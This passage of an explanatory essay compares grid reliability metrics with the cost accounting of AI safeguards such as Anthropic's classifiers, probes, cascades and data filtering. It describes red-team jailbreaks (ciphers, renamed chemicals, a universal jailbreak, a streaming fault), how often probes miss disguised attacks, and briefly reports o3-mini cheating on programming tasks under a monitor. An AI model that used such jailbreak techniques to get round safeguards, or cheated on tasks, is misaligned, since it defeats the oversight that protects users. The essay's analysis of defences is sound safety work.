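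Zhang and colleagues found a way to avoid the repeated runs for batteries. Simulators generally assume that batteries charge whenever there is a surplus and discharge only in a shortage, with the longest-lasting battery going first. Zhang and colleagues proved that no other rule leaves less demand unserved. They could therefore rewrite the rule as an optimisation problem, whose solution also shows how much each extra unit of battery capacity would reduce unserved demand.

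Real batteries don't always follow this rule, because their operators respond to prices and contracts. A battery discharged at five o'clock is no help in a shortage at eight. Stenclik notes that capacity payments are unusual in rewarding expected rather than actual performance, and recommends linking credits more closely to what plants do in real shortages.

### Lazard's firming cost

Lazard uses capacity credits to estimate a firming cost, which is the cost of adding enough reliable capacity to make up for a source's low credit. The price of that capacity is the "net cost of new entry": what a new reliable plant costs, minus what it would earn by selling energy. For each kilowatt of wind or solar,

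$$\text{firming cost} = \frac{(1-\text{ELCC}) \times \text{net cost per month} \times 12}{\text{yearly output in MWh}}$$

For solar in PJM, Lazard counts 12 percent of a plant's capacity as reliable and uses a net cost of $5.50 per kilowatt a month, or $66 a year, for reliable capacity. Supplying the missing 0.88 kilowatts for each kilowatt of solar therefore costs $58.08 a year. At a capacity factor of 18 percent, that kilowatt of solar produces 1.577 MWh a year, so firming costs about $37 per MWh. Adding this to a levelized cost of $86 gives $123 per MWh.

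The table shows Lazard's results for all six regions, in dollars per MWh before tax credits:

| Region | Solar credit | Solar | Solar, firmed | Wind credit | Wind | Wind, firmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 12% | 86 | 123 | 38% | 83 | 98 |
| MISO | 39% | 86 | 115 | 26% | 69 | 87 |
| Central states (SPP) | 51% | 84 | 110 | 20% | 67 | 87 |
| California | 14% | 59 | 92 | 27% | 74 | 96 |
| Texas | 17% | 73 | 135 | 24% | 74 | 110 |
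| New York | 12% | 83 | 120 | 17% | 94 | 118 |

All but one of these firmed costs fall within Lazard's range for combined-cycle gas, $51 to $129. Including Lazard's results for solar and wind with batteries, there are 24 cases. Seven are above the gas range after firming, but five of those were already above it. The two that firming pushed above the range are both in Texas, where Lazard's cost of new capacity is by far the highest. The Texas figure doesn't subtract what a new plant would earn from selling energy, and Texas has no capacity market in which anyone would pay it.

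However, the range is so wide that staying within it is a weak test. Solar and wind without batteries cost less than the combined-cycle gas average of $90 in 11 of the table's 12 cases before firming, but in only two after it. Firming therefore removes most of their price advantage over an average gas plant, but doesn't make them clearly more expensive than gas in general.

Lazard acknowledges that it adds no firming charge to gas, although gas plants are not perfectly reliable either. The omission makes little difference in this formula because gas plants spread the cost over many more megawatt-hours than a solar farm can. With the 78 percent credit that Lazard lists for combined-cycle plants in PJM, the charge would be about $2 per MWh for a plant running at 90 percent of capacity and $6 for one running at 30 percent.

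The choice of benchmark makes a much larger difference. Lazard adds enough reliable capacity to bring each solar farm up to its full rated size. A 100 MW farm in PJM earns a credit of 12 MW, so it has to pay for another 88 MW, although it produces only 18 MW on average. A combined-cycle plant running at 90 percent of capacity would need to be only 20 MW to produce as much electricity in a year, and its credit would be 15.6 MW, or 3.6 MW more than the solar farm's. Buying that difference would cost about $1.50 per MWh of solar output, compared with $37 under Lazard's benchmark. If the gas plant ran at 30 percent of capacity, it would have to be three times as large, and matching its credit would cost about $15 per MWh.

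These figures cover only solar's contribution during shortages and leave out the low value of midday power, so none of them is the full cost of solar's variability. They do show that "the cost of firming" is undefined unless one specifies what the firmed plant has to match.

Lazard also applies today's credit to a plant that will run for decades. In a preliminary forecast, PJM projected that onshore wind's credit would fall from 41 percent in 2027/28 to 19 percent in 2035/36. That change alone would raise the firming cost of wind in PJM's region from about $15 per MWh to about $20.

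### When conventional plants fail together

Planners used to credit a coal or gas plant with its full capacity, or with that capacity reduced by the share of time the plant was broken down. Stenclik argues that this overstates what such plants contribute, because it assumes that breakdowns are independent of one another.

Suppose a grid has ten gas plants, each out of order 5 percent of the time. If they fail independently, at least half of them will be out together in about one hour in 16,000. Now suppose that 1 percent of hours are bitterly cold and that each plant has an even chance of being out in those hours, but is slightly more reliable the rest of the time, so that it is still out 5 percent of the time overall. At least half of the plants will now be out together in about one hour in 160. The old method would give the plants a 95 percent credit in both cases, although mass failures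 are about a hundred times as frequent in the second.

Ming and colleagues attribute the rotating blackouts in Texas during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, and across the Southeast during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, to fuel supply problems and to many conventional plants failing at once. In Texas, gas plants accounted for a large part of the lost capacity. Ming and colleagues see no fundamental difference between these simultaneous failures and a calm spell that stops a region's wind farms. Planners had long included weather that affects many plants at once in their models of wind and solar output, but often not in their models of gas plants.

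PJM now rates conventional plants with the same method as renewables. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction* used the approach that the federal regulator had approved in January 2024. The newest figures are in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*:

| Type of plant | 2025/26 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% |
| Coal | 84% | 84% |
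| Combined-cycle gas | 79% | 75% |
| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 79% | 76% |
| Gas turbine | 62% | 59% |
| Offshore wind | 60% | 65% |
| Four-hour battery | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 35% | 37% |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 14% | 7% |

Fossil-fuel plants traditionally received credits near 100 percent, according to Cantor and colleagues. An ordinary gas turbine in PJM now gets 59 percent, slightly more than a four-hour battery and less than an offshore wind farm. A turbine that can switch to oil gets 76 percent. The 17-point gap suggests that much of the risk comes from the gas supply rather than the turbines, though the two groups may differ in other ways, such as age.

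The ratings can also change quickly. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* rates the ordinary gas turbine at 67 percent, eight points higher than a year later. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* reports that gas capacity in that auction rose by about 5,600 MW, half of it from a higher rating.

From 2026/27, New York's grid operator gives full credit to gas plants with guaranteed fuel and pipeline space, and between 55 and 95 percent to those without. The Texas operator still publishes ratings of 89 percent for gas and 72 percent for coal, based on average breakdown rates. Its planning model includes an extra allowance for plants failing together in extreme cold, based on winter storms Uri and Elliott, but the operator doesn't publish that allowance separately.

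Gas failures probably help explain solar's low rating in PJM too. Lazard lists a slightly lower credit for solar in PJM than in California, even though solar capacity equals only about 7 percent of peak demand in PJM, compared with 50 percent in California, so saturation can't explain the difference. PJM's ratings for conventional plants reflect the risk that many of them fail together in winter peak hours, and Pham and colleagues found that solar earns little credit where the worst hours fall after a winter sunset. If PJM's gas plants became more dependable in the cold, more of the remaining risk would fall in summer, and solar's credit could rise without any change to the solar farms.

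## What the cost figure for a single safeguard measures

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 with a fairly full account of their cost. One classifier screened requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other screened its replies. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, they raised the share blocked from 14 percent to more than 95 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they also increased computing by 23.7 percent and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Both numbers depend on assumptions, much as a levelized cost depends on the discount rate and the capacity factor.

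### Where 23.7 percent comes from

Anthropic estimated the extra computing from the prices it charges customers. It took 1,000 random exchanges from Claude.ai, its chat service, and counted their tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. Anthropic then calculated what those tokens would cost for both Sonnet and the classifiers, which are versions of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

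Sonnet's list price at the time was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Haiku's was $0.80 per million input tokens. At these prices, the average exchange cost 6.7 cents with Sonnet alone, and running Haiku on both sides of the exchange added 1.6 cents, or about 24 percent.

The percentage depends on the mix of input and output tokens, because the classifiers cost the same per token for both, while Sonnet costs five times as much per output token as per input token. For a 500-token question with a 1,500-token answer, the same classifiers would add less than 7 percent. The increase can range from 5 percent, when nearly all the tokens are output, to 27 percent, when nearly all are input.

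The percentage also depends on the model being protected. The same classifiers would add less than 5 percent to the cost of a model with five times Sonnet's prices. Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent for the next generation of classifiers is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a larger model than Sonnet, so the two percentages have different denominators. List prices also include profit margins, which may differ between models.

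### Who gets refused

In a sample of 5,000 conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points is 19 extra refusals. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance.

The classifiers blocked requests about chemistry more often than requests overall. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, Claude refused 3.6 percent of requests on its own and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. The classifiers also blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. An average over all users is low because most of them never ask about chemistry.

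Cunningham and colleagues later measured a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for their own version of the first-generation system, which had different rules and thresholds. The size of the claimed improvement depends on which baseline is used. Anthropic's summary of the next generation reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but measured from 0.073 percent, the drop would be 32 percent.

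Refusals could easily cost more than computing. If each conversation counts as one exchange, Anthropic's classifiers used about $4.20 of computing, at list prices, for every extra refusal. If a refusal wastes an hour of a chemist's work, the loss is more than $4.20.

The cost figures also describe a different system from the one in Anthropic's best-known test. In that test, outside attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. The version that added 23.7 percent to inference compute used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons, so the 3,000-hour result does not measure its robustness. When Anthropic let the public attack a chemical-weapons version in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak after five days.

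### One retrained layer

The classifiers cost so much partly because they repeat work that Claude has already done. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and by the last few it has built a detailed representation of what the text means. A separate classifier has to build its own. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) tested two ways to avoid this. One was to retrain a copy of the model's final layer to judge whether a prompt was harmful, leaving the other layers unchanged. The other was a probe, a very small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers the model's layers produce as they process the text.

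The classifiers were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked about making biological weapons. Each was tested on how many harmful prompts it caught at false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent. The single retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that needed about 25 percent extra computing. A probe did about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2 percent extra.

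The study gives illustrative costs of 4.25 percent for the retrained layer and 0.1 percent for the probe, because publishing the true costs would reveal confidential details of the model's design. The saving is surely large, since one layer is a small part of a large model, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate it.

The safeguard that uses the least compute is not always the fastest. A small separate classifier can run alongside the main model without delaying the first word of the reply. The retrained layer may delay it, because the main model first has to process an added question about whether the prompt is harmful.

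The performance figures also need some caution, because the classifiers read only prompts and nobody had attacked them directly. Some of the test prompts came from people who were trying to get past other classifiers. An attacker working against the retrained layer might find weaknesses that those prompts missed.

### Percentages of different things

Other developers publish percentages that look similar but have different bases. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that checks content against a written policy. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) presents a small classifier that reads another model's internal representations while that model writes, and *StepGuard* (2026) presents a model that checks the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Researchers who filter training data may report the filter's share of training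 compute.

| Safeguard | Published cost | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% | Price of running the unguarded model |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | Computing the model uses on a prompt |
| Safety Reasoner | Up to 16% | Total computing in some launches |
| PGuard | 0.82–2.26% | Time to serve a request |
| StepGuard | 7.24% | Time an agent takes over a task |
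| A training-data filter | 0.83% | Computing used to train the model |

Some of these figures are easy to convert. If Safety Reasoner uses 16 percent of total computing, it adds 19 percent to everything else, which is closer to Anthropic's 23.7 percent. But converting the filter's 0.83 percent into a share of running costs requires knowing how much people use the model after its release.

The percentage of time a safeguard takes up depends on how long the task is. StepGuard takes 0.6 seconds per check and runs about four checks per task, for a total of 2.5 seconds. That is a small part of a 35-second task, but a single check would be a large part of a one-second reply.

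Some costs aren't measured in computing or time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences on six open models and measured extra tokens, refusals of safe requests and lost accuracy on exam questions. They found that the original papers on such defences usually report only some of these effects.

The safeguards ranked differently depending on the measure. SmoothLLM, which processes each request in several rounds, was among those that used the most tokens. Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request before answering, cut the share of unsafe requests that one model accepted from 15 percent to 0.5 percent, but it made another model refuse more than half of a set of safe questions that contained sensitive words. A simple statistical check for odd-looking text used almost no extra tokens and barely reduced accuracy, but it often blocked ordinary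 questions and hardly reduced the number of unsafe requests that got through.

A safeguard's cost per request can look low because it refuses many requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares two defences for models that read both images and text. ECSO used about 1.4 times as many tokens as no defence. SAGE cost less per request on a Gemini model but refused 76 to 100 percent of harmless requests. A refusal presumably takes fewer tokens than an answer.

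### Costs outside the percentage

The percentages for running a classifier leave out the cost of building it. Anthropic's staff had to write rules about what to block, generate examples and train the classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than classifiers based on language models. But training one type of probe on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. The team avoided most of that expense by designing probes that learned from short prompts and still worked on long ones, a saving that would not change a figure for running costs.

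Developers also pay people to attack their safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties for the prototype test, in which participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours. It paid another $55,000 for the public demonstration, which took about 3,700 hours. The prototype bounties come to about $20 an hour, so they probably understate the cost of the same work at professional rates. Anthropic's own staff also had to review the reports. The test uncovered a fault in the surrounding software that let users keep receiving text after a classifier had flagged it, so developers need to test more than the classifier.

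These sums are large compared with the cost of running a simple filter. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) calculates the cost of each check by multiplying a server's hourly rent by the time the check takes. The cheapest classifier costs $0.17 per million requests, and one based on a small language model costs about 80 times as much. Anthropic's $95,000 would pay for the cheapest classifier to check more than 500 billion requests.

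Developers have to keep retraining classifiers after release as attackers find new tricks. In Anthropic's public demonstration, attackers used ciphers and replaced the names of chemicals with harmless words. OpenAI says ordinary classifiers also need retraining when the policy changes, and that collecting enough examples can be slow and expensive. Safety Reasoner avoids retraining for policy changes by reading the policy each time it runs, but it costs more to run.

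Some costs fall over time. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more compute for safety, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so its 16 percent figure may be well above the long-run cost. A figure that leaves out upkeep will be too low.

### A levelized cost for safeguards

The LCOE method can put one-off and running costs into a single number. The tokens that a model processes for its users take the place of megawatt-hours:

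$$\text{levelized cost of a safeguard} = \frac{\sum_t (B_t + U_t + c\,N_t)/(1+r)^t}{\sum_t N_t/(1+r)^t}$$

*B* is the developer's spending on building and testing the safeguard in period *t*, *U* is upkeep, *c* is the running cost per token, and *N* is the number of tokens served. As before, *r* is the discount rate.

In a hypothetical example, a training-data filter costs $3 million before the model's release and nothing afterwards. A classifier costs $600,000 to build and red-team, $100,000 a month to maintain and 2 cents per million tokens to run. If the model serves 10 trillion tokens a month for a year, the filter's cost is $3 million spread over 120 trillion tokens, or 2.5 cents per million. Building, red-teaming and maintaining the classifier costs $1.8 million, or 1.5 cents per million tokens, and running it adds 2 cents, for a total of 3.5 cents.

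The filter is cheaper in that case, but a different volume or lifetime can reverse the ranking. These results, in cents per million tokens, leave out discounting:

| Tokens per month | Model's lifetime | Filter | Classifier | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 12 months | 12.5 | 9.5 | Classifier |
| 2 trillion | 24 months | 6.3 | 8.3 | Filter |
| 10 trillion | 6 months | 5.0 | 4.0 | Classifier |
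| 10 trillion | 12 months | 2.5 | 3.5 | Filter |
| 100 trillion | 6 months | 0.5 | 2.2 | Filter |

At 2 trillion tokens a month, the filter is cheaper than the classifier if the model stays in use for more than 17 months. The threshold falls to eight months at 10 trillion tokens and about five weeks at 100 trillion. The filter resembles a nuclear plant, with nearly all its cost at the start, while the classifier resembles a gas plant, which burns fuel whenever it runs. Discounting matters much less than it does for a reactor because models have short lives. A discount rate of 10 percent a year would raise the filter's cost over 24 months by about a tenth.

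If running the model costs $2 per million tokens, the usual overhead figure would be 1 percent for the classifier and zero for the filter in every row of the table. The filter would therefore look cheaper even in the two cases where the classifier actually costs less.

A weakness of the levelized cost is that it depends on the lifetime assumed for the safeguard. A developer might reuse the filtered data for its next model, which would spread the $3 million over more tokens. A separate classifier might also carry over to the next model. A probe or a retrained layer works only with the model it was trained on, so the developer has to train a new one for each model. Someone who wants a safeguard to look cheap can assume a long life for it, just as an advocate of wind power can assume a windy site.

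### A token served is not a unit of safety

If the developer in the example attracts twice as many harmless users, the filter's levelized cost halves, but the filter provides no more protection. Nearly all the tokens in the denominator come from harmless users.

Dividing a safeguard's cost by the number of attacks it blocks would better reflect its purpose, but a safeguard that deters attackers would look worse because it would have fewer attacks to block. A classifier that stops one catastrophic request a year would look very expensive because its whole cost would be divided by one, just as a gas peaking plant has a high levelized cost because it generates few units of electricity. The count would also include attacks that the model would have refused without the safeguard, as Claude did with 14 percent of the attempts in Anthropic's test.

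Two safeguards with the same overhead may protect against different things. PGuard adds up to 2.26 percent to serving time and screens for 29 categories of risk, including jailbreaks and cyberattacks. One of the small classifiers that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested needs about 2 percent more computing and screens only for biological weapons. Neither can replace the other, so the similar percentages don't help a developer choose between them.

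Protection can vary widely even within one kind of threat. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for detecting cyberattacks missed 2.4 percent of requests disguised with known jailbreaks, 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42 percent of attacks that another AI model had rewritten as part of a story. The probe costs almost nothing to run in all three cases.

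To compare probes by a single score, Kramár and colleagues had to weight each kind of error. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity less than half the weight of a missed attack. They explain that attacks are very rare and that they almost never want to block ordinary users. A developer who worried more about a single successful attack could choose other weights and prefer a different probe.

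### Where the figures work

A developer still needs to know whether a safeguard is practical to deploy at all, and a rough percentage is often enough to tell. Nobody could sell a chatbot that refuses 44 percent of requests, as Anthropic's prototype did. Cunningham and colleagues write that even the later version's computing cost and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the system, which gave Anthropic a clear target for the next version. Kramár and colleagues warn that using a model as capable as the one it protects to check every exchange could double the cost of the service. For most developers, that estimate would be reason enough to look for something cheaper.

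The percentages are also sound for comparing versions of one safeguard on the same traffic. Anthropic compared its trained Haiku classifiers with an untrained alternative that used instructions to make Sonnet itself look for chemical weapons. On the same 1,000 exchanges and at the same list prices, the simplest form of that alternative would have added about 89 percent to the cost of running the model, nearly four times as much as the Haiku classifiers. The Haiku classifiers also blocked more jailbreaks and refused fewer ordinary requests, so Anthropic could choose them without deciding the dollar value of a blocked attack.

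## How safeguards change one another's cost and effect

A classifier's running cost depends on how much text it reads, and another classifier in front of it can reduce that amount. Anthropic made its newer system affordable this way. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the old pair of classifiers, which read requests and replies separately, with a single "exchange" classifier that reads each reply together with its request. Red-teamers found fewer vulnerabilities in it, but it cost 50 percent more to run than the old pair. The team then built a cascade, in which a smaller exchange classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the large classifier.

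### The arithmetic of a cascade

The small classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the large one and passes on about 10 percent of traffic. If the large classifier's cost is 1 and *p* is the share of traffic that reaches it, then

$$\text{cost of the pair} = c_{\text{small}} + p \times c_{\text{large}} = 0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$$

Adding the two classifiers' separate costs would give 1.33, about three times their actual combined cost. The small classifier accounts for 77 percent of that combined cost because it reads ten times as much as the large one.

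What each classifier costs depends on whether the other is already there:

| Classifier | Cost on its own | Cost of adding it to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.33 | −0.57 |
| Large | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.33 | −0.47 |

Adding the large classifier to a system that already has the small one raises the cost by only 0.10, while adding the small classifier to a system that has the large one lowers it by 0.57. The small classifier accounts for 77 percent of the combined spending, but a developer who removed it for that reason would more than double the total cost.

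The pair of classifiers is cheaper than the large one alone as long as the small one passes on less than two thirds of its traffic. Anthropic's first classifiers blocked chemistry questions far more often than other questions, so a service for chemists would probably send more than 10 percent of its traffic to the large classifier. If it sent half, the pair would cost 83 percent as much as the large classifier alone.

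The large classifier also allows the small one to be less accurate. A classifier that flags a tenth of all traffic is unusable on its own, because it would refuse every request it flags. In a cascade, a false alarm only sends the request to the large classifier for a second reading. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore use a weak, cheap model and set it to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets. The full system still refused only 0.036 percent of requests.

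A classifier that reads only a tenth of the traffic resembles a peaking plant, which looks expensive per unit because it seldom runs. Take again the hypothetical classifier that costs $1.8 million to build and maintain for a year and 2 cents per million tokens to run, in a service that handles 120 trillion tokens in that year. If it reads everything, it costs 3.5 cents per million tokens. If a cheap classifier in front of it passes on only a tenth of the traffic, it costs 17 cents per million tokens it reads, about five times as much, but only 1.7 cents per million tokens the service handles, about half as much.

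### A probe instead of a small classifier

For the production version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a probe on Claude's activations, the numbers its layers produce. They estimate that a probe covering all 46 layers of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would use about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

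The production probe runs on all traffic and passes 5.5 percent of it to the large classifier. For those exchanges, the system averages the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55 percent and the classifier's at 45 percent.

The table compares the four systems. A serious hole is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Running cost (old pair = 100) | Serious holes per million attempts | Requests refused |
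|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. The two-stage version also runs its large classifier on a newer model, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this update alone cut the cost by a factor of three. That would leave a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, less than the 2.3 that the 0.43 implies. The table fits the 0.43 better, because 27.8 divided by 0.43 and 3.5 divided by 0.055 both put the newer large classifier at about 64 on this scale, a reduction from 150 by a factor of 2.3. On either reading, the update reduced the cost by at least as large a factor as the cascade did.

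The production version's 3.5 percent is a share of the old safeguard's cost. The old safeguard added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, so the equivalent overhead is 3.5 percent of 23.7, or about 0.8 percent. This is close to the "roughly 1%" that Anthropic gives for traffic to Claude Opus 4, but the comparison is only approximate because the 23.7 percent came from an older system guarding a different model.

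The refusal rates are also measured differently from the earlier 0.38 percent, which was an increase over the unguarded model's rate. The 0.073 percent is the share of live requests that a rebuilt version of the old pair refused in its first week. Before releasing it, Cunningham and colleagues had set its threshold so that it refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. A refusal rate therefore depends partly on the threshold the developer chooses.

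The production version refuses about 140 more requests per million than the two-stage cascade. At the first classifiers' cost of 1.6 cents per exchange, it also saves about $3,900 in computing per million exchanges, or roughly $28 for each extra refusal. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who gets refused. The two versions guarded different models at different times, so the probe may not account for all of the difference in refusals.

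The last improvement in security is less certain than it looks in the table. Red-teamers found 13 serious holes in the old pair in 695,000 attempts, and one in the production version in 198,000. If the production version were as vulnerable as the old pair, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none in that many attempts. The case for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. Across the three newer systems, red-teamers found eight holes in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade after substantial effort.

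### Why the cheaper pair worked better

Cunningham and colleagues also tested which detectors work best together when both read everything. They used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming and set each detector and pair to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. Alone, the probe let fewer attacks through than the small classifier and did almost as well as the large one. They then tried different pairs, averaging the two detectors' scores in each.

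Combining the small and large classifiers gave a modest improvement over either alone, at a cost of 1.33. Combining the probe with the large classifier gave a substantial improvement and let through the fewest attacks of all, at a cost barely above 1. A developer would not have expected so large a difference between the pairs from price or performance alone.

This seems to be because the probe makes different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by each detector's suspicion score, the large classifier's ranking was closer to the small classifier's than to the probe's. Both classifiers are language models that read the text from scratch, while the probe uses Claude's internal activations, though it was trained on much the same examples. The benefit is similar to the diversity benefit between solar panels and batteries on a grid.

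The team chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges it used to score the pair, which slightly inflates every pair's score. Equal weights did almost as well when the probe was paired with the large classifier. As in the test of the retrained layer, the attacks targeted other systems, so they may have missed weaknesses that the probe and the classifier share.

The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers did. In the production version, these mistaken flags mainly give the large classifier more questions to process, rather than burdening the scientists who asked them.

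### Filtered data and circuit-breaking

Safeguards can also complement each other when they act at different stages of a model's development and use. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained some on ordinary text and others on text without material on dual-use biology, which has both medical and military applications. Their concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A classifier offers little protection for these models because the user can delete it.

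Their filter is itself a cascade. A keyword search checks every document, and only those containing at least two suspect terms go to a small classifier. This keeps more than 91 percent of documents from reaching the classifier, which would otherwise have had about twelve times as many to check. The classifier took an estimated 0.83 percent of the computing used to train the model.

The team could also skip the classifier and discard everything the keywords caught, which used less computing but wasted text. In the final stage of training, keywords alone removed 9.4 percent of documents, while keywords followed by the classifier removed 5 percent. As in Anthropic's cascade, the second check is worth its extra computing because it corrects the first check's false alarms, but here a false alarm deprives the model of a useful biology paper.

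Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, with no visible loss of general ability. On one type of test of that knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit-breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of harmful material. When they trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, but the effect of filtering lasted.

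But a model that has never learned a fact can still use it if the prompt supplies it. The filtered models did well on an open-book test, where the prompt included the passage containing the answer. Circuit-breaking made models do badly on this test too, so it covered the main weakness of filtering. Models with both safeguards were generally protected at least as well as models with either one, though some gaps remained.

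How much circuit-breaking adds to data filtering depends on how people will use the model, though the cost of the two safeguards would be the same regardless. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. They also note that a filtered model's ability to use information it is given could be useful to a company that keeps control of its model. The company could train the model without dual-use biology, then supply that knowledge from a database to users it trusts. Circuit-breaking might destroy the ability this company wanted to keep.

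O'Brien and colleagues also taught the filtered models false information about biological threats, expecting this to make them safer still, but it often raised the models' scores on the tests of dangerous knowledge. They guess that even false documents made the models focus more on biology and helped them pick out plausible answers. If so, the models may not have become more dangerous, but the developer would have paid for an extra safeguard with no clear benefit.

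### When a new defence weakens an old one

Most studies would miss these effects. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) observes that evaluations usually test each risk separately or compare safety with usefulness, and seldom check whether a defence against one risk changes the model's exposure to another.

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, ran one of the first large tests of combined changes to a model. They applied pairs of methods for correcting facts, unlearning dangerous knowledge and compressing the model, in both orders, for a total of 417 combinations. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for instance by setting many of its parameters to zero ("pruning"), but it also tended to make unlearning less effective.

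The order in which the methods were applied often mattered. With one unlearning method, pruning the model before unlearning instead of after changed the score on a test of hazardous knowledge by 17 or 22 percentage points, depending on the pruning method. With another unlearning method, RMU, the difference was only 2 or 3 points. RMU also combined well with methods for correcting facts, so methods don't always interfere with one another. Scores on a standard exam of general ability hardly varied between combinations, so a developer who looked only at general ability would have trouble telling the good combinations from the bad.

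In that study, only unlearning was clearly a safeguard. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested combinations in which both methods were. They took two defences against harmful answers, two against leaking private data and two against stereotyping, and applied them in ordered pairs to six small open models. Their measure is the share of the first defence's benefit that the second one reverses:

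$$\text{share reversed} = \frac{\text{risk after both} - \text{risk after the first}}{\text{risk at the start} - \text{risk after the first}}$$

For example, one of Meta's Llama models gave harmful answers to about 65 percent of a set of dangerous requests. Training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers cut this to 46.7 percent. Meng and colleagues then made the model unlearn a set of facts that stood in for private data, and the rate of harmful answers rose to 51 percent, reversing 23 percent of the first defence's benefit. When the same unlearning followed a form of adversarial training instead, the rate fell further, from 29.5 to 25.9 percent.

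In 57 of the 144 cases, the second defence reduced its own target risk but weakened the first. Many of these losses were tiny, but in 31 cases the second defence reversed at least a tenth of the first one's benefit, and in ten at least half. Twelve of the 31 involved the same adversarial training, which weakened both defences against stereotyping on all six models. In 81 cases, the second defence strengthened the first at least slightly, so adding up their separate benefits would have understated the protection more often than it overstated it.

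Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these results may be due to chance, especially the small ones. The results also varied between models of the same family. Unlearning reversed 70 percent of the safety gain on a small model from Google's Gemma family but added to the gain on a larger one. A developer therefore has to test two defences together on the model it plans to release to find out whether they are compatible.

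In some of the conflicts, the second defence moved the model's internal representations back towards where they had been before the first. Meng and colleagues tried penalising this shift during the second round of training. In the six conflicts they selected, the penalty reduced the damage to the first defence while the second still worked. The repair is promising, but the developer has to know which earlier protections to preserve.

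Even an instruction in the prompt can interfere with the safety training a model already has. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence called PriorityGoal, which relies on explicit safety instructions, on six open models:

| Model | Unsafe requests accepted without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 31.5% | 7.5% |
| Mistral | 28.0% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek | 18.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| Gemma | 11.1% | 11.5% |
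| Llama | 7.5% | 25.6% |

The instructions helped the three models that initially accepted the most unsafe requests, but had no effect on or harmed the three that accepted the fewest. Six models are too few to establish a rule. Still, a developer who had seen only the result for Phi could have added the instructions to Llama, using almost no extra computing, and more than tripled the number of unsafe requests it accepted.

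### Training on the reasoning that a monitor reads

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why monitoring a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT), is useful. A standard language model can do only a limited number of reasoning steps before it writes the next word, so for a long problem it has to use its own text as working memory, much as a person does long division on paper. The monitor can be cheaper than the model it watches. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to catch a stronger model, o3-mini, cheating on programming tasks.

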